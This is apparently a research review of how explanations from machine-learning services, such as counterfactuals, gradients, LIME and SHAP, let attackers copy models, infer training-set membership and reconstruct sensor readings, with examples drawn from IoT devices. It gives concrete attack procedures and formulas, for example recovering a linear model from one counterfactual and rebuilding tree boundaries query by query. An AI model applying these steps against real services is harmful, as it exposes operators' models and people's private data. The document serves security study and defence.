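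Services often process gradients before showing them, and the evidence on whether this hinders copying is mixed. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly noisy versions of an input to produce a cleaner saliency map. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients. In the MEGEX experiments, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a reference input, helped the attacker on two image collections but were less effective on CIFAR-10.

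### What a counterfactual gives the copier

Suppose an alarm depends on two readings, a and b, and sounds when 3a + 4b reaches 25. An attacker knows neither the weights nor the threshold. They submit (0, 0), which raises no alarm, and the service returns the nearest point that would raise one, (3, 4).

The shortest route from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle. The step from (0, 0) to (3, 4) is therefore perpendicular to the boundary, which means that the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. Since (3, 4) also lies on the boundary, the threshold is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. For any input x and its nearest counterfactual x′, the attacker can calculate

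$$\hat w=x'-x,\qquad \hat t=\hat w\cdot x',$$

where ŵ is the recovered list of weights and t̂ the threshold. One exact answer thus gives the direction and the position of the boundary. It doesn't give the scale, because 6a + 8b = 50 describes the same line, but either version raises the same alarms.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one counterfactual is enough to copy a linear model with any number of features if the service uses straight-line distance or another smooth distance. The result also covers the decision boundary of logistic regression.

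With other distances, each answer reveals less. Suppose the service minimises the sum of the absolute changes to a and b. The smallest change that triggers the alarm from (0, 0) is then to raise b alone, so the service returns (0, 6.25). The attacker learns one point on the boundary but not the boundary's slope. A second request from (1, 0) returns (1, 5.5), and the two points determine the line. For p features, Otto and colleagues' procedure generally needs p + 1 counterfactuals. The first shows in which direction the service moves an input, and the others supply enough points on the boundary to determine it.

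These proofs assume exact answers and readings that can take any value, but real sensors have a limited range. If a can't exceed 2, for example, the nearest permitted counterfactual to (0, 0) is (2, 4.75). An attacker who applied the formula to that point would get a boundary of 2a + 4.75b = 26.56, and the resulting copy would sound an alarm at (0, 6), where the original would not.

An approximate search causes a different error. If it stops slightly beyond the boundary, at (3.5, 4.5), the formula gives 3.5a + 4.5b = 32.5, and the copy misses the alarm at (0, 7). Both answers are still useful to the attacker, because (2, 4.75) is a true boundary point and (3.5, 4.5) is a labelled example close to one. But the attacker has to collect more answers and fit a model to them.

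Some services return *robust* counterfactuals, which lie a set distance beyond the boundary so that they remain valid if the readings change slightly. This margin protects the model less than one might expect. Otto and colleagues show that with a smooth distance, one robust counterfactual and one label are enough to copy the model if the attacker knows the margin, because the direction is still correct and the attacker can subtract the margin.

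### Counterfactuals as training data

Most models don't have a straight boundary. For these models, attackers can use counterfactuals as additional training examples. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on small neural networks trained on three public tables. One was Adult, which holds records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The model trained on it predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each record they submit, attackers add two examples to their training set: the record with its label, and the counterfactual with the opposite label. This splits the examples evenly between the two labels, and many of them lie near the boundary.

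The more the attacker knew about typical records, the better the attack worked. The table shows the copy's fidelity on the Adult dataset when the service returned one counterfactual per request.

| What the attacker knows about the data | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Has records from the same source | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how common each value of each feature is | 86% | 93% |
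| Knows neither | 82% | 84–86% |

Knowing the original model's architecture made no significant difference. Fidelity rose further when the service returned several varied counterfactuals for each request, which developers offer so that people can choose the most practical change.

For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on labels alone, using 8,059 records from the same source. It reached only 81% fidelity, but this may be a weak baseline. The copy predicted people's actual income brackets correctly 76% of the time. Roughly three-quarters of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that always predicted the lower bracket would do about as well. If the baseline learned little more than to give that answer, the attacker who knew nothing about the data gained only 3 to 5 points over a constant prediction. The baseline for another dataset was also unstable, rising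 from 71% to 85% when the attacker could choose among several architectures.

Later attacks changed how the examples were collected. Oksuz and colleagues describe DualCF, which requests a counterfactual and then the counterfactual of that answer, so that the copy is trained on examples from both sides of the boundary. They report that this was more efficient than using counterfactuals from one side. They also describe work by Kuppa and Le-Khac on cybersecurity models, both neural networks and gradient-boosted trees. Copies of these models did better when trained with counterfactuals than when trained on predictions alone. This is the closest published result to a network detector in a home, but the review gives no fidelity figure for it.

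### Recovering trees and forests exactly

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, for example by checking whether a camera contacted more than a certain number of destinations. These checks divide the input space into boxes, and the tree gives every point in a box the same output. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses this structure to recover the whole tree.

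The attack needs a service that returns the exact nearest counterfactual within a box chosen by the attacker, or reports that the box contains none. The attacker starts with the full input space and requests the counterfactual nearest to its centre. The feature that changes in the answer reveals a threshold, and the attacker splits the box in two at that value. The attacker then repeats the procedure in each part until no counterfactuals remain.

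A detector might use two features, destinations and repeated attempts, each scaled from 0 to 1, and raise an alarm when destinations exceed 0.4 and repeated attempts exceed 0.7.

1. The centre of the whole space is (0.5, 0.5), which is quiet. The nearest alarm lies straight up, at attempts of 0.7, so the attacker cuts there.
2. In the lower box, the service finds no counterfactual. The whole box is quiet.
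3. The centre of the upper box is (0.5, 0.85), which raises an alarm. The nearest quiet point lies at destinations of 0.4, so the attacker cuts again.
4. Two more requests confirm that the left part is quiet throughout and that the right part always raises an alarm.

An attacker can use five requests to recover the detector and prove that the copy is complete. An attacker who sees only labels can't prove this, because a small alarm region might always lie between the points they have tested.

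Khouna and colleagues tested the attack on trees from several public datasets, and on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The forests predicted reoffending from the COMPAS criminal-justice data. Exact recovery took an average of about 74 requests for forests of 5 trees and 148 for forests of 50, which had more than 9,000 nodes each. A large forest can be copied with so few requests because its trees repeat one another, and the combined rule may be much simpler than the forest. The COMPAS data also had only five features, three of them yes-or-no, which keeps the number of distinct boxes small.

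The worst-case number of requests grows very quickly with the number of features. Khouna and colleagues derive an upper bound of 249 requests for a tree with four thresholds on each of 3 features, and about 19.5 million for a tree with four thresholds on each of 10 features. In the experiments, the attack usually needed far fewer requests than PathFinding, an older method for exact recovery that requires the service to identify the leaf that produced each answer. The gap was smaller for large trees on the two datasets with more than 40 features.

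Khouna and colleagues also compared exact and approximate counterfactuals as training data for ordinary copying methods, including DualCF. The approximate ones usually gave better copies, perhaps because they were more varied and did not all lie on the boundary. An operator who replaces exact counterfactuals with approximate ones may therefore stop the proof-based attack but slightly help statistical copying.

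### Attributions as a guide and as a training target

LIME weights and SHAP values show which features are worth changing, though they point to the boundary less directly than a counterfactual does. AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by the same three authors as the review of 25 studies, changes the features that these explanations mark as important, looks for places where the decision flips, and trains a copy of the model on the results.

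Oksuz and colleagues report that AUTOLYCUS used 100 requests to closely copy a logistic regression trained on breast-cancer data. Complex decision trees were harder to copy and required a larger, more varied starting dataset. The attack didn't work on images, where LIME and SHAP scored individual pixels. An attacker learns much less about which query to try next from a single pixel than from a named feature such as connection rate. Sensor features usually have names and units, so an IoT service's data may resemble tabular data more than images, although nobody in this line of work has tested that.

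Other attacks train the copy to reproduce the explanations along with the predictions. Oksuz and colleagues highlight one image study for its clean comparison. In that study, adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. The gains were probably smaller on the first two because predictions alone were already sufficient for those easier images.

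Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, apply the idea to graph neural networks, which take a network of connected nodes as input. Their examples are molecules, with atoms as nodes. The service returns a label and an importance score for each node. Different explainers score on different scales, so the attack compares only the order of the scores. Whenever the original ranks node i above node j, training penalises the copy by

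$$-\log\sigma(E'_i-E'_j),$$

where E′ is the copy's own importance score and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is small if the copy also ranks i well above j.

An attacker can also use the explanation to create more training data without sending more requests. Ma and colleagues delete some of the least important nodes, or alter their connections, and keep the original label. That label is still correct if the explanation is right that these nodes don't matter, but otherwise the copy is trained on false labels. Oksuz and colleagues report that on one set of molecules, the method increased fidelity by 11.59 percentage points over a copy trained on predictions alone. The gains varied by architecture and explainer. Traffic between household devices also forms a graph, but results on molecules don't show how well the attack would work on that traffic.

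### Small models on constrained devices

Sensors and cheap gateways have little memory, so they tend to run small trees and linear models, which attackers can recover exactly. None of the experiments involved copying a model from such a device, so the consequences described here are inferred from how the attacks work.

Exact counterfactuals are hard to compute for a large forest. Khouna and colleagues used an optimisation solver and gave each run four processor threads with up to 4 GB of memory per thread, which is well beyond what a microcontroller has. For a linear model, however, one short formula gives the nearest counterfactual, and for a single small tree the program can check every box into which the tree divides the input space. An explainer on a small device is therefore more likely to return the exact counterfactuals that the strongest attacks require.

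But a small model is also easy to copy without explanations. The table gives estimates of how many requests an attacker needs to copy a linear detector with 20 features, assuming the attacker can submit any input.

| What the service returns | Requests |
|---|---|
| Alarm or no alarm | About 200 |
| Exact score | 21 |
| Exact score and its gradient | 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 |
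| Nearest counterfactual, sum of absolute changes | 21 |

The figure of 200 comes from 20 searches of ten decisions each. Each search halves an interval along a line ten times, which locates the point where the line crosses the boundary to about a thousandth of the line's length. Twenty well-chosen crossings determine the boundary. At one decision a minute, this takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, so removing explanations from this detector would delay a patient attacker by about that long. Explanations matter more when the operator allows only a few requests, or when the attacker has to change a reading physically, for example by heating a room.

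For trees, the explanation probably adds more. An attacker with only labels has to search for every threshold and can't be sure of finding them all, whereas the exact attack on forests needed fewer than 150 requests on average. With a limit of 100 explanations a day, that attack would have taken two days. But it sends an arbitrary box with each request, which few services would accept. The nearest common equivalent lets users fix the readings they can't change, which would give an attacker only part of that control.

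Access to the inputs may be the larger obstacle. In the published attacks, the attacker enters feature values directly. A network detector calculates its features from packets, so an intruder who wants a particular connection rate, number of destinations and average gap between packets has to produce traffic with all three. Some combinations may be impossible, and each attempt could set off a real alarm. An installer's interface that accepts invented readings removes this difficulty, so the model is easier to copy through that interface than through the device itself.

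## Can explanations show whose data trained the model?

Explanations can help an attacker tell whether a record was in the training data, mainly when the model has overfitted. A model overfits when it learns its training records so closely that it performs much better on them than on new ones. If it performs about equally well on both, most published attacks do no better than guessing. Researchers have tested these attacks on shopping records, hospital stays, loan data, photographs and, in one study, sensor readings.

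### Why membership matters

Membership in the training data is sensitive when the data come from a group that people would not want to be linked with. The clinic's fall detector is one example, because its training records all came from patients. Another would be a heating model trained only on homes in a support scheme for tenants with unpaid bills. Anyone who shows that a home's readings are in that data learns that the tenants were in debt. If the manufacturer had trained the model on data from all its customers, membership would show only that the household owns the thermostat.

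Concern about membership inference, which means working out whether someone's data was in a dataset, predates model explanations. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) cites a 2008 attack that did this with aggregated genetic data, and notes that the UK's data-protection regulator lists membership inference as a threat in its guidance on auditing AI. The operator may also face legal consequences. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that reveals whose data trained it is more likely to count as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation.

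Membership inference only tests whether a particular record was in the training data, so the attacker must already have a candidate record. For a wearable, the attacker could be an employer or insurer who already receives the person's activity data. For a thermostat, it could be a landlord who holds the account. The attacker submits the record to the explanation service like any other query and examines the answer.

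### Gradients that are smaller for training records

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels of the training records. A large network can bend its decision boundary around individual records, so that each lies well inside the region for its own label. Records outside the training set lie near the boundary more often. A small change to an input near the boundary can change the output a lot, so the gradient there tends to be large.

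The logistic regression from the previous section has weights of 3 and 4. A record that scores 0.8 has the gradient (0.48, 0.64), because each weight is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.2. For a record that scores 0.99, the multiplier is only 0.99 × 0.01, so the gradient is about (0.03, 0.04). An attacker who sees the second gradient can tell that the model is very sure of this record, even if the service hides the score.

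Shokri and colleagues turned this into a rule. They measure how widely an explanation's entries φ₁ to φₙ spread around their mean, and accuse the record of membership if the spread is small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2\le\tau.$$

For the two gradients above, the sums are about 0.013 and 0.00005. To choose the threshold τ, the attacker trains *shadow models* on similar data to imitate the target. The attacker knows which records trained the shadow models, and can therefore find the threshold that best separates those records from others. With three shadow models, the attack was nearly as accurate as it would be with the best possible threshold.

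The table shows how well Shokri and colleagues' target models performed on old and new records, and whether the gradient attack worked.

| Dataset | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases (600 features) | 100% | 75% | Worked |
| Texas hospital stays (6,170 features) | 98% | 52% | Worked |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
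| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
| Diabetic patients (127 features) | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
| Adult census records | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

Overfitting seems to be necessary for the attack to work, but not sufficient. The models for the two photograph collections overfitted heavily, but the attack failed on them because the spread of the gradient varies so much between images that membership makes little visible difference. The patient data, though sensitive, did not leak measurably because that model had hardly learned its training records.

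The attack's success also depends on the number of features. On artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no link between gradient size and membership with up to about 100 features, but a clear link with roughly 1,000 to 10,000. A thermostat or motion detector supplies far fewer than 100, so this attack would probably fail against a small home model, though nobody has checked.

In these experiments, Shokri and colleagues found no additional leakage from explanations when the attacker could already calculate the model's loss, which measures how far its output is from the true label. But calculating the loss requires both the true label and the model's scores, and an attacker who lacks either may still learn something from the gradient.

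LIME and SmoothGrad, which query the model on many altered inputs, gave the attacker no advantage over guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspect this is because the altered inputs don't resemble real records, and the model's behaviour on them has little to do with what it memorised. They consider this as much a flaw in the explanations as a protection, since an explanation of a model that has memorised its data should reflect that memorisation. Because each LIME explanation took several seconds to compute, they tested LIME on models trained on only 1,000 records. On the purchase data, the gradient attack also failed in that setting.

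Explainers that return the most influential training records reveal training data directly. A training record often influences its own prediction, so a person who submits it may get it back. This attack has no false positives, because the explainer returns only training records. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost an entire training set this way when the data had many features, and found that unusual records, including those of minorities, were at particular risk.

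### Distance to the decision boundary

If training pushes the boundary away from a record, the nearest counterfactual for that record should be further away as well. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, built an attack on this distance. The attacker needs only one counterfactual for each candidate and doesn't need its true label. The simple version accuses a record if the distance exceeds a threshold. A more careful version allows for the fact that some records lie far from the boundary whether or not the model has seen them:

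1. Request the counterfactual for the candidate and calculate its distance.
2. Train shadow models on other data, and calculate the candidate's distance to its counterfactual under each one.
3. Fit a bell curve to the logarithms of those distances. The curve describes what to expect if the candidate is not a member.
4. Accuse the candidate if the distance from step 1 would be very unlikely under that curve.

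Suppose a patient's counterfactual is between 1.8 and 2.4 units away under the shadow models, but 4.1 units away under the clinic's model. The clinic's model then has unusually high confidence in its prediction for this patient, most likely because it was trained on the patient's record.

The results were uneven. Oksuz and colleagues report that the careful version reached an AUC of 0.679 on HELOC, a home-loan dataset, with a method that looks for realistic counterfactuals. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. In several settings with the Adult data and with diabetes records, the attack scored close to 0.5. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, it works best when the model has overfitted and the data have many features.

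### How often an accusation is right

An average such as the AUC is a poor guide to whether any one accusation is reliable. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, meaning the share of members that an attack finds when it may wrongly accuse only a small fixed share of non-members. In the home-loan setting, the attack found 5.13% of members while wrongly accusing 1% of non-members. How useful that is to an attacker depends on how many of the candidates are members.

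| Members among 10,000 candidates | Members accused | Non-members accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 257 | 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 5 | 99 | 5% |

Most experiments use the first row's even split between members and non-members. That split might be realistic for an insurer who already knows that about half of its customers in a town attend the clinic. Testing everyone in the town is closer to the second row, where 19 in 20 accusations are false. Even so, an accused person's chance of being a member is 5%, up from 1%, which may be enough for an insurer who doesn't need proof.

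Connected devices may improve these odds, because a household contributes many records. Suppose a landlord tests 20 records from one home, either all or none of which were in the training data, and accuses the household only if the attack flags at least two. If the errors were independent, this would catch 27% of member households and wrongly accuse 1.7% of the others. If one household in a hundred were a member, 14% of accusations would be right. Readings from the same house resemble one another, so the errors wouldn't be independent and the real gain would be smaller. The membership studies discussed here test single records, so they may understate the risk to a household.

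An average can also understate the risk to the most exposed people. Oksuz and colleagues note that, across these studies, outliers and hard-to-learn records leak more information. A patient with a rare gait would be easier to find in the fall detector's training data than a typical patient.

### Disturbing the features marked as important

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Please Tell Me More*, use the explanation to guide further queries. The attacker submits a photograph and gets back a map of the pixels that mattered to the prediction. The attacker then alters the most important regions, or the least important ones, by increasing amounts and records how the model's confidence changes. Ezzeddine and colleagues report that confidence in members (images from the training data) drops when important features are altered. This may be because part of the model's confidence in a member comes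 from details it memorised from that image, which the alteration destroys. The attacker trains a classifier on shadow models to tell members from non-members by these changes in confidence.

This attack worked on images, where the one based on the spread of the gradient had failed. Oksuz and colleagues report AUCs of about 0.915 to 0.931 on CIFAR-100 for seven explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. The attack identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. If one in a hundred candidates were a member, 18% to 27% of those flagged would be members, compared with 5% in the home-loan example.

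The control experiment mentioned earlier showed that only part of this success comes from the explanations. Liu and colleagues divided each image into segments and disturbed the segments without consulting an explanation. Much of the gain seems to come from querying the model with many disturbed copies of each image, which an attacker can do even when a service provides no explanations.

### Surrogates that reveal more than the model

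A published set of rules, such as a decision tree, can reveal more about whose data trained a model than access to the model itself, even though the rules contain less detail. Naretto and colleagues attacked decision trees built with Trepan, an algorithm that imitates a complicated model with a tree. According to Allana and colleagues, the attacks succeeded more often on the trees than on the models they imitated. Trees leaked more when they imitated overfitted models than when they imitated well-regularised ones, which training had kept from fitting individual records too closely.

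A decision tree can put a few unusual people on their own branch. If a published rule for the fall detector applied only to wearers over 90 who walk more than 15,000 steps a day, it might describe a single patient.

Naretto and colleagues also attacked decision trees used as the model itself, and these too leaked more than the complicated models. On this evidence, choosing a small tree for a gateway doesn't make its training data safer.

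### One request for each record

The attacks by Pawelczyk and Liu both depend on shadow models, which require a good deal of similar data. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, replace them with a *calibration set*, a small collection of records whose membership the attacker already knows. The attacker requests an explanation for each one and converts it into a distance from the boundary. For a counterfactual, this is the distance between the record and the altered record. For LIME, the attacker uses the local linear model with weights e and intercept b:

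$$d=\frac{|e\cdot x+b-0.5|}{\lVert e\rVert}.$$

If a linear model has weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and gives the record a score of 0.9, the record's distance from the decision boundary is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A record with a score of 0.6 would be only 0.2 away. Calculating the distance requires the intercept as well as the weights, so an app that displays only a bar chart of weights would leave out part of what the attacker needs.

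Next, the attacker looks for the threshold that best separates the known members from the known non-members. The attacker also has to establish which side of it the members are on. Members are usually further from the boundary, but with DiVE, an explainer that generates altered photographs, they were closer. Testing each new candidate then takes one request.

The table gives the share of correct answers when half the candidates were members. The first row is a simple attack that uses no explanations and treats every correctly classified record as a member. The last three rows are ways of finding counterfactuals. The Location dataset has 446 features.

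| What the attacker uses | Purchases | Texas hospital stays | Location | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the label is correct | 69.2% | 65.2% | 66.1% | – |
| LIME | 85.0% | 64.0% | 71.0% | – |
| NICE | 84.8% | 62.7% | 74.0% | 50.6% |
| Wachter's method | 92.1% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 49.1% |
| Growing Spheres | 95.0% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 49.2% |

Shokri and colleagues found no leakage in the spread of LIME's weights, but Hamdache and colleagues calculated a distance from the same kind of explanation and got 85% on the purchase data, as the LIME row shows. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to its safety. DeepLeak, a comparison of 15 explanation methods, found that properties such as an explanation's sensitivity predicted leakage better than the type of method did.

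The best figure, 95%, depends on favourable conditions. The purchase data have 600 features and 100 classes, and the model had overfitted badly. The simple attack's success rate is 50% plus half the difference between the model's accuracy on training records and new ones, so the 69.2% in the first row of the table implies a difference of about 38 percentage points. When Hamdache and colleagues tried LIME on a purchase model that generalised better, the distances for members and non-members were almost indistinguishable. On the Adult data, every counterfactual method performed at chance. On the hospital data, LIME and NICE did slightly worse than the attack without explanations, although that attack needs to know the true label.

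Hamdache and colleagues calibrated the attack behind their purchase results with 300 known members and 300 known non-members, although they say that about 30 records are enough. Smaller sets worked nearly as well in their own test, where the attack on Wachter's method was right 92.8% of the time with 30 records of each kind. Obtaining even 30 known members is the harder part. Hamdache and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have helped to train a shared model or might find leaked records. In a federated IoT system, every participating household knows that its own readings are members, but those may be too similar to calibrate an attack on other households' data.

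In these tests, LIME ran the model on 5,000 altered records for each request. An older attack, which uses only the model's labels and finds the boundary by trial and error, scored 87.4% on the purchase data and 89.2% on Location in a somewhat different set-up, with about 10,000 requests per record. Its Location score is higher than that of any explanation in the table. The main advantage of explanations to an attacker is that they work within a request limit that would stop the older attack.

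Hamdache and colleagues don't report how many members the attack finds at a low false-positive rate. If the attack misclassified 5% of members and 5% of non-members, and one candidate in a hundred were a member, only about 16% of the candidates it flagged as members would be members.

An explainer can leak membership even when it fails to produce an explanation. Growing Spheres searches outward from a record for a counterfactual and stops at a certain distance. On the purchase data, it found none for 11.3% of members but only 1.1% of non-members, because members tend to lie further from the decision boundary. An app that replied "no alternative found" would therefore give evidence that the record was in the training data, and the operator might not think of that message as an explanation.

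These attacks also get around defences that protect only the confidence scores. MemGuard, for example, adds carefully chosen noise to the scores to mislead the attacker's classifier. Hamdache and colleagues' attacker never sees the scores, so the noise has no effect. An earlier attack by Yao Ma, Xurong Zhai and colleagues (2024) also works without the scores. It removes features in an order based on the explanation until the label changes, which takes hundreds of requests per record. To stop either attack, an operator would have to change the explanation or the model.

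### Sensor data and a first defence

Ezzeddine and colleagues ran the one study on sensor data mentioned earlier, using two datasets. One holds 14,980 records of electrical brain activity, which a model uses to predict whether a person's eyes are open. The other holds about 20,000 records of Wi-Fi signals, which a model uses to predict which building someone is in. The attacker trains shadow models on answers collected from the service, then trains a classifier to recognise members of the training set. On the brain data, the classifier was right 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% with them.

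This result is hard to interpret, though it looks like strong evidence for IoT systems because the brain data have only 14 features. Ezzeddine and colleagues don't state what share of the tested records were members. They trained the target model on 45% of the data and kept 10% for validation. If they tested the attack on those two groups, 82% of the tested records were members, and always answering "member" would have been right more often than their attack was. Each record is also a set of readings, so finding one in the training data would identify a person only if the attacker knew whose readings they were.

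Ezzeddine and colleagues tested a defence that combines *active learning* with differential privacy. Active learning starts from a small random part of the data and repeatedly adds the records the model is least sure about. Many records therefore never enter the training set and can't be exposed. Differential privacy was applied by limiting each record's influence during training and adding random noise. The table shows the results on the brain data with differential privacy alone, from the weakest protection to the strongest.

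| ε | Accuracy of the model | Attack without counterfactuals | Attack with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

Only the strongest setting kept the attack with counterfactuals well below its original level, and it lowered the model's accuracy by 14 percentage points. The drop was much larger on the Wi-Fi data, where the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 40%. The low attack figures also call for caution, because if half the tested records had been members, an attacker with 26% accuracy could have reversed every answer and been right 74% of the time. Such figures make more sense if most of the records were members and the attacker's classifier had started labeling almost all records "non-member".

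Adding active learning gave mixed results. When Ezzeddine and colleagues used it to select records before training with ε = 1, the attack with counterfactuals fell to 29% on the brain data, but the model's accuracy fell to 66%. At ε = 10, the same combination kept 56% of training records hidden from an attacker without counterfactuals, but only 9% from an attacker with them. Active learning alone barely reduced accuracy. It needed 77% of the brain data and only 10% of the Wi-Fi data, leaving the rest out of the model. An IoT operator with far more readings than the model needs could get a similar benefit by training on fewer of them.

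Differential privacy may have left a gap in these experiments because it covered only the training of the model. The counterfactuals came from NICE, which builds each one using values from a real record with a different label. Ezzeddine and colleagues set up NICE with the unprotected training data, so a counterfactual could contain information that never passed through the protected model. They did not test whether this is why counterfactuals helped the attacker so much. An explainer that used only the protected model, and no training records, would stay within the differential privacy bound.

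## Can an explanation reveal the sensor readings it explains?

An explanation can reveal the sensor readings it explains, and for the simplest models it reveals them exactly. The victim is the person whose live reading the service explained, even if the model never trained on that person's data. The risk therefore differs from membership inference, and most defences against leaks of memorised training data do not reduce it.

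### Live readings and training records

Oksuz and colleagues separate two problems that are both called inversion. Older attacks recover what a model memorised about its training records. A live reading reaches the model after training, so the model can't have memorised it. The reading leaks because the explainer computes the explanation from it, and an attacker who learns how the two are related can reconstruct the reading from the explanation.

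Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested their attacks on records the model had never seen. The attacks don't seem to require overfitting. Training neural networks with dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting, usually made the attacks more accurate, apparently because it smooths the relationship between inputs and outputs.

The attacker also starts from something different: someone's explanation report, perhaps from a leaked log or a shared screenshot, instead of a candidate record.

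Some reports include the sensor readings, so a reader needs no attack to learn them. Luo and colleagues note that IBM's demonstration and the SHAP software library show the readings next to the SHAP values, while Google's demonstration showed only the SHAP values. A counterfactual also contains much of the original record. For example, a report might show that the camera would have raised no alarm with 12 destinations instead of 60, and list the other features as unchanged. The reader then knows the values of all the features. The attacks below matter when the operator has left the readings out.

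### Working backwards from a SHAP value

In a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value is the weight times the reading's distance from its average, because adding the feature to any group of others changes the expected output by exactly that amount. The attacker can solve this for the reading:

$$x_i=\mu_i+\frac{\phi_i}{w_i},$$

where φ_i is the SHAP value of feature i, w_i its weight and μ_i its average in the reference data. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can turn a SHAP value back into a reading.

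Suppose a linear ventilation controller runs its fan faster in warmer rooms, and an attacker owns one of these controllers. The attacker's app shows a SHAP value for temperature of −0.4 at 20 °C and 1.6 at 25 °C. The value rose by 2 over 5 degrees, so the weight is 0.4 per degree. A value of −0.4 therefore means 1 degree below average, which puts the average at 21 °C. If another home's report shows −1.2, the room was 3 degrees below average, at 18 °C.

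Each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, so an attacker can recover the sensor readings from an explanation using two of their own records, however many features the model has. The two records must differ in every reading.

The calculation assumes that both homes share the same model and the same reference data. If the manufacturer used each home's own history as the reference, and the other home's average was 19 °C, then −1.2 would mean 16 °C and the attacker would be wrong by 2 degrees. The attacker could still track temperature changes in that home, because a rise from −1.2 to 0.4 means that the room warmed by 4 degrees, whatever its average.

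It also assumes precise values. If the app rounds to one decimal place, −1.2 could be anything from −1.25 to −1.15, which still gives the temperature to within an eighth of a degree. But if the weight were 0.01 per degree, every temperature within 5 degrees of the average would round to zero. Rounding therefore mainly hides readings that hardly affect the output.

Many explainers fill in missing features with values from reference records. With these explainers, the simple formula holds for a linear model even when the features are correlated. It fails with some other versions of SHAP, which let one reading affect another reading's SHAP value when features are correlated.

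Linearity is the assumption most likely to fail. If the fan reaches full speed at 26 °C, all higher temperatures may get the same SHAP value, and the attacker then learns only that the room was at least 26 °C. If the SHAP value follows a curve that always rises or always falls with temperature, the attacker needs more readings of their own to trace it.

Interactions between features break the formula in a way that can help the attacker. The heating controller in the invented house heats hardest when the room is both cold and occupied. With the same four outputs as before, the SHAP value for temperature alone is:

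| | Room cold | Room warm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone home | +35 | −35 |
| Nobody home | +25 | −25 |

All four values are different, so even if the operator removed the occupancy value from the report to protect the resident, a reader could still tell from the temperature value whether anyone was home.

### Exact recovery from linear models

In *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics*, a technical report that wasn't peer-reviewed, Toma and Kikuchi (2024) proved a version of this result that doesn't require the attacker to know the formula. The attacker collects records and their SHAP values, then fits a linear regression that predicts the records from the values. If the target model is also linear and the attacker has more records than features, the regression recovers every reading without error. The proof assumes exact SHAP values and, although the report doesn't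 say so, a non-zero weight for each feature, because a feature that the model ignores always gets a SHAP value of zero.

A small example in the report shows how much the attacker's method matters. Toma and Kikuchi invented ten records with four features, trained the target model on five of them and attacked the other five. When the target was a linear model, an attack using regression recovered the inputs exactly. An attack using a decision tree on the same model had an average error of 1.00, on features that mostly lay between −1 and 2. An operator who tested the service only with the tree would have missed a complete leak. When the target was a decision tree, the regression attack had an average error of 0.54.

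Toma and Kikuchi then attacked five types of model trained on the Adult census data, bank-marketing records and credit-card records. The linear models leaked the most, but the attack did not recover their inputs perfectly when the attacker had few records. Toma and Kikuchi attribute the remaining error to the explainer, which approximates SHAP values by sampling orderings of the features. But in a linear model each feature makes the same contribution in every ordering, so sampling adds no error, and the attacker's training may have contributed instead.

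In their tests, LIME explanations also let an attacker infer sensor readings better than random guessing, but they leaked less than SHAP explanations at every size of the attacker's dataset. One might expect LIME to leak less for a linear model, whose gradient is the same in every home, because a LIME explanation that estimates the gradient reveals the model but not the reading.

### Recovery from commercial explanation software

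Most models aren't linear. Luo and colleagues, whose attack Toma and Kikuchi later adapted, tested it on four kinds of nonlinear models: neural networks, support-vector machines with curved boundaries, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. They trained these models themselves on six public datasets and explained them with software from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They ran the Google and Microsoft tests in the cloud and the IBM test on a local copy of the software. The experiments therefore show that the explanation software of 2022 leaked, but they don't show that anyone took data from a company's customers.

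They considered two attackers. The first already has records similar to the victims'. This attacker submits the records, collects the SHAP values, and trains a small neural network to turn SHAP values back into records. With 100 requests, the attacker recovered features with an average error of 10% of each feature's range.

That figure needs a baseline, because an attacker with similar records can guess reasonably well without any explanation. The table shows the average error for a neural network trained on the Adult data and explained on Google's platform. DeepLIFT, an attribution method, traces a network's output back through its layers.

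| What the attacker uses | Average error, as a share of the feature's range |
|---|---|
| SHAP values | 7.7% |
| DeepLIFT | 15.3% |
| LIME | 18.8% |
| A random record from similar data | 19.3% |

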